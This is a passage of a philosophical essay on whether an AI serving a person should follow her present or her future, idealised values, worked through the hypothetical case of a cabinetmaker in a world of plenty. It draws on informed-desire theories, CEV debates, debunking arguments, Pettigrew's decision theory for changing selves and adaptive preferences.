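In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, cognitive psychotherapy, his term for the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Only information may change the person's desires in this process, and no therapist recommends better values. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who should ask whether he would prefer the new job after this therapy.

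Under Brandt's test, someone would go over the facts with Ana until she fully absorbed them: machines will make the tables, nobody will go without, and her neighbours will like her anyway. If her love of the workshop then faded, it was irrational. Brandt expected certain wants to fade this way, including exaggerated ones caused by early deprivation. But any want that survives the facts counts as rational whatever its origin, so Ana's love of the workshop could pass even if she only had it because her father praised nothing else.

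But informing someone changes her situation as well as her judgement. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a film you wouldn't watch if you already knew it. Concluding from this that the film is worthless to someone who hasn't seen it would be the kind of mistake philosophers call the conditional fallacy.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, tried to avoid this problem by turning the informed person into an adviser. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who knows himself and his surroundings completely and vividly and makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton considers what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. In his example, a traveller called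 Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his informed counterpart, may not need a drink, but he wants Lonnie to want clear fluids. A reader of the LessWrong post answered the film example in the same way, saying that he might well advise someone to see a film he had enjoyed without wanting to see it again himself.

Suppose that at two hundred and forty Ana spends her days on a game that took her eighty years to learn. If the AI let that Ana make the decisions, it might fill the town with equipment for a game nobody else can play. As an adviser to her forty-year-old self, she would not recommend this. She might tell her to keep the workshop, take Fridays off and stop lying awake over a customer's sideboard.

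The older Ana doesn't automatically qualify as Ana+ either. Ana+ would know vividly what both two centuries of ease and two centuries at the bench are like. The older Ana has lived through only one of these, and she may not remember being forty very well. Some philosophers add that Ana+, as the adviser, can't sensibly want Ana to want something that Ana could only come to want irrationally, so Ana+ must be able to get her advice across to Ana.

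Railton's definition still doesn't settle which life Ana should choose. Advice fitted to A's circumstances works for Lonnie because he will be much the same man after the drink, but Ana is choosing her future circumstances and the person she will become. Ana+ can give equally good advice to a cabinetmaker in a town that needs tables and to a player in a town that doesn't, without telling Ana which to become. To tell her that, Ana+ has to prefer one whole life to the other.

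### Michael Smith and the hope of agreement

If Michael Smith is right, it doesn't matter whether we idealise Ana at forty or at two hundred and forty, because both would give the same advice once fully rational. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he also has a fully rational self advise the actual one, but he adds that what someone has reason to do is whatever all fully rational agents would want done in her circumstances. Their desires would therefore have to converge, whatever they wanted at the start.

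Smith didn't claim to have proved that people's idealised desires would converge. He was encouraged by how often moral argument has brought people to agree, and accepted that without convergence the kind of reasons he described would not exist. Opponents reply that someone could know everything and reason perfectly but still want only to eat bricks. Past agreement is weak evidence against this claim, because the people who agreed were all human and mostly had similar needs.

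Even if fully rational agents converge, that might not help Ana. Smith counts a person's tastes among her circumstances, so such agents can agree that a wine lover should have wine and a beer lover should have beer. They could likewise agree that people who love cabinetmaking should have workshops and people who love play should have time to play. Ana will be each kind of person at different times, so their agreement might not settle which of her preferences an AI should serve.

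### Whether one person can compare the lives

Rosati (1995) named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Part of their appeal, according to Rosati, is that the adviser can apparently rank lives that seem to have no common measure, even if we could never work out the ranking ourselves. But Rosati doubted that anyone could be in a position to do this, as did David Sobel. In a footnote to *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel recalls his earlier example that nobody can give you an accurate experience of all your possible first kisses, because after the first few you are no longer someone who has never kissed anyone.

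A woman who has lived in plenty has trouble experiencing need. She can still plane a board, but she can't go back to being someone whose customers will have no table to eat at unless she finishes. Ana at forty can't yet experience an idle afternoon as someone who has never worried about a bill.

The adviser might live the lives one after another, but then each affects how she experiences the next. Or she could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. She would then experience each life's first kiss as a first, but her temperament would still affect how she compares the memories. For example, how much forty years of careful joinery move her will depend on how patient she is, and with the older Ana's temperament she may find them rather dull.

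John Stuart Mill proposed trusting competent judges, people fully acquainted with both options. The older Ana has experienced both, first working for a living and then living at leisure, but she worked two centuries ago and may no longer be fully acquainted with working life.

Some versions of the theory require less of the idealised self. Sobel notes that David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination, and that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs. Sobel still thinks informed-desire accounts are the most plausible theories of well-being available. An AI could also manage with much less than a ranking of every life. Ana+ may be unable to rank the workshop against the game and still be quite sure that both are better than two hundred years of staring at a wall.

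### Presentation, order and mood

Velleman found a different problem in Brandt's definition. The same facts can be presented to a person in different forms, and some forms move her more than others. We could tell Ana that a machine makes in four minutes a table that takes her eleven days. Or we could show her a film of a girl doing her homework at a table Ana made, and of the girl's own children using it thirty years later. Both are true and vivid, but they would move her toward different choices. Brandt's standard of being "fully and vividly informed" doesn't determine which to use.

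Even if Ana considers both presentations, along with every other accurate one, she has to consider them in some order. In 2008 a LessWrong commenter called Marcello raised this problem with Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating people's values. He pointed out that small accidents, such as your mood when you heard an argument, could influence which arguments you came to trust. These differences could grow as you kept reflecting, so that the result depended on accidents nobody thinks should matter.

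Suppose Ana is in a bad mood when she first hears the argument that people only admired work because they were poor. If she accepts it, she may later dismiss a good defence of craftsmanship as nostalgia. Had she heard the defence first, in a better mood, she might have dismissed the other argument as an excuse for laziness. She considers the same arguments in both cases, but their order and her mood can change her conclusion. Two hundred years of plenty would involve many more accidents of this kind, such as which friends she makes in the first decade and whether any of them practise a craft.

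Yudkowsky relied on CEV's requirement of coherence, under which the AI would leave such cases alone. Another reader tolerated some arbitrariness. He imagined a thousand copies of one thoughtful man living together "comfortably and immortally" and discussing what the AI should do until a large majority agreed on a plan. Slightly different versions of this group might choose different futures, but he would accept one picked at random, because an uncertain answer can still be far better than a disaster.

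That seems right about disasters, but a random draw between good futures would do little to reassure someone who wants a particular one. The reader's copies also deliberate in material abundance, and that choice needs defending, just as it would if CEV assumed abundance during its fifty years of growing up.

How often order changes the final answer is an empirical question, and nobody has run Ana's two centuries in different orders to compare the results. Marcello's objection shows that claims of convergence need evidence, but some of a person's values may still survive every order and mood.

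### If wanting makes things good, why correct the wanting?

Enoch's objection in *Why idealize?* (2005) applies to people who think things are good for us because of our attitudes to them. He compared correcting someone's desires to maintaining a watch. We change the battery because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if a workshop is good for Ana because she wants it, then according to Enoch there is no independent fact that her informed desires could track more accurately.

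One argument for deferring to an idealised self is that informed desires give more believable results. Enoch thought this wasn't enough, because anyone can adjust a theory until its results look right. Another argument is that in ordinary life we trust people's desires more when they know what they are choosing. Enoch argued that we do so because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that value is already there for people to discover. He allowed that someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position.

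Sobel replies that if Ana wants a life of play because she imagines her friends will always be free, she wants a life that isn't available. Informing her gives her an accurate idea of the actual life, and he argues that her attitude to that life is the one that should count. The procedure has to be right about what the option would be like, not about how good it is. Sobel compares this to a careful ice cream test, in which the testers cleanse your palate between flavours and vary the order without assuming that you ought to prefer any particular one.

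He also denies that your uncorrected wants are more truly yours than your corrected ones. If you would love pineapple but have never tasted it, eating some would still benefit you, and the benefit wouldn't be alien to you in any worrying way. Parents who say "try it, you might like it" are appealing to the child's own tastes. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

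Sobel has answered a good part of the objection, but his answer also limits which of Ana's changes count. It supports telling her how leisure feels after the novelty wears off and whether people still drop in when they no longer need a table. It gives no reason to count a change that happens only because long ease has made her dislike effort. The tester in the ice-cream test should have a clean palate, and neither Ana does, because the older one has had two hundred years of comfort and the younger one forty years of needing the money.

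### Carlsmith and the choice of procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had taken something like the ideal-adviser theory as his best guess about ethics. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he explains why he no longer expects it to supply an authoritative standard. He compares people with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written in a slot for its goals. We could make the robot much cleverer and check that the slot still contained the same goal. People have no such slot. They have habits, feelings, loyalties and half-formed opinions, many of them in conflict, and the idealising procedure is supposed to turn these into values. We can't check whether the procedure has distorted a person's true values by comparing its output with them, because the theory defines those values as the output.

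Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain why, except that the patterns are a bit like happiness, and probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which Galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith assumes that the ordinary Joe would agree after the same changes, but the ordinary Joe still has to decide whether those changes gave Galaxy Joe insight or ruined his judgement.

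Another of his cases is closer to Ana's. People who spend time in machines that produce bliss often come to think that this is the highest good. The machines give the brain a strong reward, but one no different in kind from that of travel or good food. Either the users have found out how good the experience is, or they have acquired an addiction that they endorse. It isn't obvious that full information would let us tell which, and a life of plenty could raise the same question without any machine.

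The facts alone don't single out one procedure. Carlsmith, following Hume, points out that if some facts can't determine what you should want for its own sake, more facts won't either. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give a theory against an intuition, or whether to ask Ana when she is calm or when she is excited. Carlsmith adds that what she ends up wanting may depend on which books she reads first, much as Marcello argued.

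Ana could choose the procedure herself. This gives her meta-preferences authority over her love of the workshop, although both are things she happens to want. Her views about procedures may also conflict, and she could choose badly. If she picked a procedure that fixed her opinions before she had learned much, we would want to say that a better-informed Ana wouldn't have picked it.

That suggests using the procedure she would choose once idealised, which is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would elect. A procedure can also make people approve of it without improving them, since someone you had brainwashed into loving paperclips might thank you for it. So the older Ana's gratitude for two hundred years of ease is very weak evidence that they improved her, because she would be glad of them if they had made her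 love play.

Carlsmith can still treat some preferences as mistakes, even if his plausible idealised selves disagree about much else, because almost none of them would want to torture cats or spend everything on eating bricks. A reader of the essay suggested idealising in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. This seems sensible for obvious improvements, such as removing the threat of extinction or some destructive conflicts. Ana at forty would presumably agree to think about her future when she was rested and had no bills to pay. But the reader admitted that the hard questions come back after a few such steps.

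Carlsmith himself would treat idealised selves as possible advisers and take responsibility for deciding which to trust. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self. Ana could likewise hear out a wiser Ana who loves play, and still choose the workshop. This approach accounts for her part in making her own values, but it gives an AI less guidance. Even if the AI correctly predicted what she would choose, on Carlsmith's view the prediction would be one more fact for her to consider and wouldn't bind her.

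### Values that scarcity formed

Ana's love of work may be an adaptive preference, and some philosophers argue that we should distrust values because of where they came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this kind of argument with a pill. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments put natural selection in the place of the pill. They claim that selection shaped our values, and that it favours what helps creatures reproduce whether or not it is good.

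The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street apply this argument to all moral values. Others apply it only to particular attitudes, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that animals matter less than people. We can make a similar argument about scarcity. Groups that praised hard work and condemned waste probably survived more winters, whether or not hard work was good in itself. Ana then learned to admire work from the people who survived. An example from Dale and Saad fits a world of plenty well, although they use it for another purpose. In it, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief after fully reflecting on how evolution produced it.

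Some values that came from scarcity don't need debunking. If Ana objects to waste because other people are hungry, her objection is sound while they are hungry and lapses when nobody is. Only the part that remains, such as her disgust at a bin full of food in a town where food is free, needs another defence.

The same argument applies to values formed by plenty. If two centuries of ease would make almost anyone love play, whether or not play is worth loving, then the older Ana's love of play gives us little reason to think it is. Even without need, her tastes would still be shaped by influences such as boredom, fashion, rivalry with her friends or the amusements an AI happens to provide. This is a problem for defenders of her values who might say that scarcity pushes people towards certain values and plenty merely removes that pressure.

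A better argument for trusting judgements made in plenty would look at particular biases. People competing for too little food have a motive to believe that outsiders deserve less of it. If everyone has enough, that motive weakens, and we might trust their opinion of outsiders more, but their opinion of effort could become less trustworthy. So we would have to ask how scarcity and plenty affect people's judgement of each value, which is much harder than deciding whether to trust the rich or the poor.

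Showing that someone would have had other values in another life also isn't enough to discredit the values they have. Carlsmith observes that people become attached to their home town and family, and would have become attached to different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. Few of us think this discredits the attachment. Dale and Saad worry that an AI trained to accept good debunking arguments might go too far. Having learned to drop prejudices that come from tribal loyalty, it might also stop treating friends and family as important.

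Even a successful debunking argument only lowers our confidence in a value. If Ana learns that she came to love work because of scarcity, she has a reason to be less confident that work is valuable, but she hasn't learned that play is better.

### What realists, constructivists and subjectivists should conclude

A moral realist, in the sense used here, thinks that some things are good whatever anyone's attitude to them. On this view, Ana's present and revised preferences may both be mistaken, and the revised ones aren't more accurate just because they came later. The realist should ask which conditions help people recognise what is good, and give a revised preference weight to the extent that it formed under those conditions. Debunking arguments also threaten the realist most. If nothing connects our values with the truth about what is good, neither keeping Ana's preferences nor revising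 them would help, except by luck.

A realist needn't conclude that one of the Anas has made a mistake. Kirwin discusses why realism about some tastes looks silly. If you like vanilla ice cream and I like peanut-butter-cup, it would be strange to insist that one of us is wrong. If the workshop and the game are both good, Ana could pursue either without making a mistake, and the realist has no objection to letting her choose.

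In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) describes Railton as holding that what is good for a person consists of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. But these facts concern what an informed version of her would want her to want, so most of the doubts about idealised selves apply to Railton's account too.

Constructivists like Street hold that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure of reflection would yield from the attitudes people actually have. Dale and Saad compare these facts to facts about etiquette, which no one tries to debunk because our attitudes settle what is polite. A constructivist should accept a revised preference if reflection would lead there from Ana's present outlook, but not if two hundred years of habit simply replaced that outlook. However, the older Ana has an outlook too, and reflection from it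 may support play. Each result would be correct for the Ana who started from it. Constructivists therefore have good reason to care about legitimate value change, in which each outlook gives Ana grounds for accepting the next. They can't ignore debunking either, because learning where a value came from can change what reflection yields, as the example of wasted food shows.

For a subjectivist, what is good for Ana depends on her own desires. The simplest version supports following her preferences as they change, because no desire has more authority than another, but it gives no way to choose between present and later desires when they conflict. A subjectivist who follows Sobel would correct Ana's expectations about material abundance and defer to what she wants after that correction. Carlsmith would add that Ana still has to decide which corrections to trust.

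Nobody has settled which of these views is correct. Dale and Saad favour a kind of parliament in which competing moral views all have some influence on the AI. Another option is to defer to Ana's idealised selves, betting that they agree. If they do, she gets the right answer, and if they don't, there was no right answer for her to miss. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this bet is safe only for people who don't yet know what they value. Ana, at forty, is quite sure what she values, so if her idealised selves disagree and the AI defers to one of them anyway, she may lose a workshop she loved because of the order in which that imagined self heard the arguments.

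## Decision theory for people whose values will change

The real Ana could lose her workshop if an AI defers to an idealised version of her, so we might ask what she could decide for herself at forty. In standard decision theory, she chooses rationally if she takes the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, she scores each possible outcome by how much she values it, multiplies each score by how likely she thinks the outcome is, and adds up the results. This works for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because she will dislike getting wet as much in an hour as she does now. But she may value different things after two hundred years of plenty, so when a choice affects her that far ahead, she also needs to know which values to use.

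### Choosing a life she can't imagine

L. A. Paul drew attention to this problem in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you what something is like and you couldn't have learned that any other way. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) gives the example of tasting durian for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes your values or something else central to who you are. Paul thinks becoming a parent is transformative in both ways, and living through two centuries of material abundance presumably would be too.

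Each kind of change causes a different problem. Ana can't score the play-centred world by what living there would be like, because she doesn't know what it would be like. Even if she did, she would have two sets of values to score it with. Paul claims, in a passage Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, that someone who has never had a child can't make an informed, rational decision by imagining what having one would be like. She doesn't conclude that such choices can never be rational.

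Several philosophers think we can know more in advance than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling gives you some evidence about parenthood, and Amy Kind's suggestion that someone with a good imagination can scale up from babysitting. Ana could try to scale up from a fortnight by a lake, but this seems optimistic, since people enjoy a fortnight off partly because it ends.

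Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, treats Ana's ignorance of her future tastes much like her ignorance of the weather. Randell explains that Pettigrew would have her list the values she might come to have and give each a probability, using statistics and other people's reports. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance she would come to score the play-centred world at 9, and a 30 percent chance she would find it empty and score it at 2. She can then use the weighted average, 6.9, as its score.

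Prospective parents can ask other parents, but Sarah Moss doubts that this gives them knowledge of their own chances. Even if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a woman who plans to refuse an epidural may have quite different odds. Ana's position is much worse. Nobody has lived for two centuries without need, so her 70 percent is a guess.

Paul also objects that someone who chooses her life from statistics isn't choosing authentically. She suggests choosing for revelation, so Ana would take the new life to discover what it is like and who she would become. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) suggests instead that if Ana believes some lives are objectively meaningful, she can follow that belief and be both rational and authentic. Khan, in *Rational preference in transformative experiences* (2021), replies that Paul neglects traditional accounts of decision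 theory. On some accounts, Ana's scores merely summarise her preferences, so if she prefers the workshop, she doesn't need to know what play is like. Randell suspects that a preference is no better than a score if both are uninformed.

Ana can't avoid the problem by refusing the new life, either. Rushton points out that someone who decides in her early twenties never to risk a transformative experience will still be a different person in middle age.

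### Weighing one Ana against the other

Suppose Ana did know how she would feel, and that she would come to love play whichever world the AI built. Her scores are:

| | Work-centred world | Play-centred world |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Ana at 240 | 3 | 9 |

Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational person should consult only the preferences she has before a choice or also those she will have afterwards. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, would consult both and take a weighted average. In a 2021 post of the same name on the blog Open for Debate, he compares a person to a group made up of her selves at different times. The current self makes the group's decisions for a while and then steps down. Since her decisions affect the later selves, she should give their values some weight, though she may give her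 own a bit more.

Let *w* be the weight on present Ana, which leaves 1 − *w* for the later one. The two worlds then score:

Work: 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 7*w*

Play: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

Work wins if *w* is above 0.5, and play wins if it is below.

We might set the weight by counting every remaining year of Ana's life equally. If she loves work for another forty years and play for the hundred and sixty after that, *w* is 0.2, and play scores higher, by 8 to 4.4. If she died at eighty, she would never reach the years of play, and work would score higher. A longer life therefore reduces the influence of her present values, although nobody has found anything wrong with them.

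Pettigrew thinks we may reasonably give more weight to selves who are close to us in time or who share more of our values. In one of his examples, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that once he retires he will want his children to have it. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money. If weight depended only on time, a strong enough wish in retirement could outweigh his present one. Under Pettigrew's proposal, the more extreme his later wishes become, the less they count.

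Giving less weight to future selves whose values have changed more protects Fernando's present values if he becomes greedy in old age, but it also discounts the selves who have learned most. An American in 1800 who used this rule would give the least weight to the future self whose views on race had changed most. If Ana learns something important about work over two centuries, her new opinion counts for less the more she has learned.

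The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl, Sophie, when his feelings about having an introverted or an extroverted child will change as he gets to know her. If he describes the outcome simply as becoming Sophie's parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he separates the introverted Sophie from the extroverted one, adopting scores 0. He proposes describing everything that any of his selves will ever care about. For Ana, that would include whatever matters in a game that takes eighty years to learn.

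Pettigrew admits that his approach leaves a good deal of room in setting the weights, so an AI that adopted it would have to ask Ana how much her later self should count, or choose *w* for her.

### Whether a 9 means the same to both

Decision theorists often measure how much someone wants something by the risks she would take to get it. Suppose a world where everyone starves scores 0 for both Anas, and Ana at forty is indifferent between the play-centred world for certain and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the work-centred world and a 60 percent chance of starvation. If we score work 10 for her, play scores 4. The later Ana might be indifferent between work for certain and a one-in-three chance of play, with starvation otherwise. We can score work 3 and play 9 for her, but 6 and 18 would represent her preferences equally well.

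If we use 6 and 18, work scores 6 + 4*w* and play scores 18 − 14*w*, so work scores higher only when *w* is above two-thirds. With 60 percent of the weight on present Ana, work scores higher on the first scale but play scores higher on the second. The later Ana would accept the same gambles on either scale, so we can't use her choices to pick one.

One proposal is to score every self's worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that someone who kept imagining new horrors would then give a lemon ice cream a higher score without enjoying it more. Conversely, if abundance led Ana to imagine far better worlds, her score for the play-centred one would fall even though she liked it as much as ever.

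Pettigrew prefers to compare differences in how much Ana values things. The later Ana might judge that her liking for the play-centred world has grown by as much as she once preferred having her own workshop to working in someone else's. Two suitable comparisons like this are enough to put both Anas' values on one scale. This seems reasonable for someone looking back over five years. After two hundred years, though, Ana may not remember how strongly she felt about the workshop. An AI deciding now would also need her answer before she could give it.

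Randell objects to measuring values by gambles for a different reason. Part of the value of mountaineering is the risk, so reaching the summit with success guaranteed isn't the same experience. If Ana's pride in a table depends partly on the real chance of ruining the wood or losing the customer, a guaranteed good life at the bench isn't quite what she loves. Material abundance also removes some of those risks, so the AI may not be able to give her the world she scored 10.

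### Parfit's lost wish to be a poet

If the AI keeps the decision open for two hundred years, Ana's love of the workshop will be a past desire by then. Derek Parfit asked whether such desires still matter. When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire was "not conditional on its own persistence". He wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. Once the desire had gone, he wondered whether it still gave him a reason to write poems.

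A wish to have soup for dinner depends on still wanting soup at dinnertime. Ana's wish to spend her days making cabinets may depend on her future wants in the same way. Her wish for cabinetmaking to survive probably doesn't, because she wants it to survive whether or not she will still care. An AI that recorded both wishes simply as a love of cabinetmaking would miss this difference.

Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly by what you wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, at least where the earlier self made sacrifices. He imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni may reasonably let that hope settle a close decision, and Pettigrew thinks we may treat our past selves the same way. If Ana spent her thirties saving for good tools instead of travelling, then at two hundred and forty she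 would have some reason not to sell them to buy a better hammock.

Parfit went further in another example, about a young Russian nobleman who signs a document that will give his inherited land to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. He becomes more conservative with age and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person and can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one. Ana could ask the AI for the same kind of promise about the workshops.

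But we may side with the young nobleman because we like his politics. Suppose instead that he makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he then grows generous with age. Few people would want her to keep that promise. The original example shows that an earlier self can have a claim, but not that the claim is strong when the later values might be better.

Some apparent changes of value aren't changes. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. He suggests that Bill still values facing death without religion but is tempted to act against that value. Similarly, if Ana stays in bed until noon at the age of 240 but still envies anyone who has been doing woodwork, her values may not have changed, and she may just find it hard to get up.

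### Choices that ratify themselves

So far, we have assumed that Ana ends up loving play in either world. It is at least as likely that her later values depend on which world she gets. Two centuries in a town that needs tables would keep her devoted to work, two centuries of leisure would make her devoted to play, and either way she would be glad of the world she got. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-reinforcing. If we instruct the AI to serve Ana's later preferences, it gets no guidance, because either world would satisfy them.

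*Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* notes that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they had. Pettigrew uses the case of Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a high risk of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk is gone. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had a different one. She should still wait, so the fact that she would be glad afterwards can't justify conceiving now.

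Pettigrew's method does give an answer in these cases, because it leaves out what each later self thinks of the world she didn't get. He compares how much the working Ana would like her world with how much the playing Ana would like hers. If the working Ana still scores work at 10, the work-centred world averages 10 for any weight. The play-centred world averages 9 − 5*w*, which is never more than 9, so the method favours work. But if we double the playing Ana's scale, the play-centred world averages 18 − 14*w*, and the method favours play whenever *w* is below four-sevenths. The answer again depends on a comparison between the two selves' scales that nobody knows how to make reliably.

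This method can also favor making people easier to please. Pettigrew considers a person who could either reduce oppression in her society or learn to like it. If her selves get equal weight, the method favors learning to like it, provided she would like it enough. Pettigrew finds this result intolerable, and it is one of his reasons for giving less weight to selves with distant values.

In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that she may approve only because the nudge changed her values.

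### Sour grapes and easy ones

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to explain adaptive preferences, which shift, without the person intending it, towards what she can get. Elster distinguished them from preferences that people change deliberately, by training themselves to be content, and from preferences that change through learning. Someone who has tried both the city and the country and learned which she prefers should keep that preference when she moves, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the available options do.

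The economist Amartya Sen thought such preferences made contentment a poor measure of how well people live. Someone with no hope of more may learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies. He cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which widows complained about their health far less than widowers did, though this was hardly evidence that the widows were well.

Martha Nussbaum described Indian women who had come to see lower pay or a husband's violence as part of life. She proposed judging people's situations by a list of central capabilities, the things everyone should be able to do or be, not only by whether they feel satisfied. She didn't think it was always bad for people to adapt their desires to what is possible, since children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are probably better off for it.

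Donald Bruckner defended more of these preferences in 2009. Almost everyone adapts to what is possible, and he saw nothing irrational in pursuing a preference formed this way if the person endorses it. Someone who can't become a concert pianist may come to love teaching the piano. It would be odd to discount that love because she would have preferred a concert career.

Material abundance gives Ana, who makes tables, as much leisure as she wants, but it also means that nobody needs her tables any more. The leisure may free her from adapting her preferences to her circumstances, because she can find out what she really likes once she no longer has to work. But if she then decides that being needed was never worth much, she is behaving a lot like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

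We should therefore treat her new love of play and her new contempt for useful work separately. She has tried play and can have as much as she likes, so she may have learned to love it. Useful work is out of reach, so we should be more suspicious of her contempt for it. We could test that contempt using Elster's point about reversal. Suppose a storm cuts off an island from its machines, and the islanders need furniture before winter. If Ana goes to help and is happier than she has been in a century, her contempt was probably sour grapes. If she builds the furniture competently but can't wait to get home, her contempt probably wasn't sour grapes.

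The younger Ana could take the opposite test by living without bills for a year or two, but this would tell us little about how she would feel after two hundred years. Nussbaum's list includes both play and the right to seek employment, so it gives us a reason to keep both lives possible but not to prefer one over the other. Bruckner's test also gives us no reason to prefer one if both Anas, after careful thought, endorse what they love.

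### The case for fixing present preferences

Our later preferences may be products of the world we are trying to choose, so perhaps the AI should hold our present ones fixed. Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi and the pill makes a good case for this. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want people killed. The later Gandhi would be glad to have taken the pill, but this gives the present Gandhi no reason to take it.

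More generally, anyone who cares about something for its own sake has a reason to protect that concern, because without it she will probably stop pursuing the thing. If Ana values skilled work in this way, coming to love play instead would be a loss by the only standards she has, so she might reasonably set *w* at 1. She can still care about her older self. Randell notes Yoaav Isaacs's view that we don't need a compromise between our current and future values, because our current values can already include concern for the future ones. If Ana's 4 for the play-centred world already reflects how happy her older self would be there, adding the older Ana's 9 counts that happiness twice.

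In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, the LessWrong user cousin_it asked how anyone could sincerely want to build an AI that served anything but their own current volition. If Yudkowsky wants humanity's best wishes to come true, an AI that served him would already try to bring that about. Some readers replied that people have to compromise to get others' help building an AI. That is a good reason to include other people's present preferences, but not to give special authority to anyone's later ones.

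Much moral progress may have come from correcting factual errors, so it may be weaker evidence against holding people's values fixed than it seems. People defended slavery partly with false beliefs about the people they enslaved. One of cousin_it's readers argued that we use many of the same methods for moral questions as for factual ones, and we have become much better at answering the factual ones. If factual corrections account for most moral progress, an AI could keep people's terminal values, correct their factual beliefs, and lose very little. For changes that factual corrections don't explain, cousin_it doubted that we have any independent evidence of progress.

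An AI could also hold to people's present preferences without stopping them from changing. If Ana wants to stay open to good arguments, that is one of her present preferences, and the AI should respect it along with her love of the workshop. If most people want their grandchildren to be free to disagree with them, an AI that prevented this would violate present preferences. On this view, the AI many people fear, which freezes the morality of one decade forever, would fail to serve some of the most important things people want.

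### Finding the preferences to fix

The argument works for Gandhi because we know exactly what he cares about. Like Carlsmith's robot, he has a single goal. But if someone asks Ana why she wants the workshop, she may say one day that she likes being useful and another day that she just loves the smell of oak. She hasn't yet had to choose between the two reasons.

Someone can want something strongly without wanting it for its own sake. Thirst feels as basic as any desire, but most of us would happily lose it if our bodies stayed healthy without it. People pay for drugs that reduce their appetite because they care more about their health or their looks, and they don't feel that they have taken Gandhi's pill.

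If the AI decides that Ana values work for its own sake, it protects the workshops for two hundred years. If it decides that she mainly values being needed, it can close them and find some other way for people to need her. Either policy could be described as holding fixed the preferences she has at forty. Telling the AI to hold them fixed therefore doesn't help it choose, and there may be no fact about her present mind that settles the choice.

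Separating factual corrections from changes of value is just as hard. Suppose a farmer learns that pigs are cleverer than he thought and stops eating them. He may not know whether he always cared about clever animals and was wrong about pigs, or whether he began to care after spending an afternoon with one.

None of this weakens Gandhi's refusal. Ana can be unsure which of her other values are terminal and still be sure that she doesn't want to become someone who enjoys cruelty. The AI could reasonably protect her from that even if it left the question of the workshop undecided.

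Her wish to stay open to change is much harder to apply. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a weaker pill, which makes him only one percent more willing to kill, and a large donation to the poor if he takes it. He might accept, and the slightly altered Gandhi might then accept a second pill for another donation of the same size. After enough pills he would be a murderer who had agreed to every step. In the same way, Ana could reach a life she would now find horrifying, with each year's Ana approving of the next. She still has to say whether those approvals are enough, or whether she may veto the life they lead to. The AI could ask her, but she would be deciding for a later self whose life she can't imagine.

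## Thought experiments about plenty and endless life

Several writers have tried to describe the life Ana would be choosing, although nobody has lived it. The best-known description of plenty is by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who published it in 1930, during a slump.

### Keynes and the love of money

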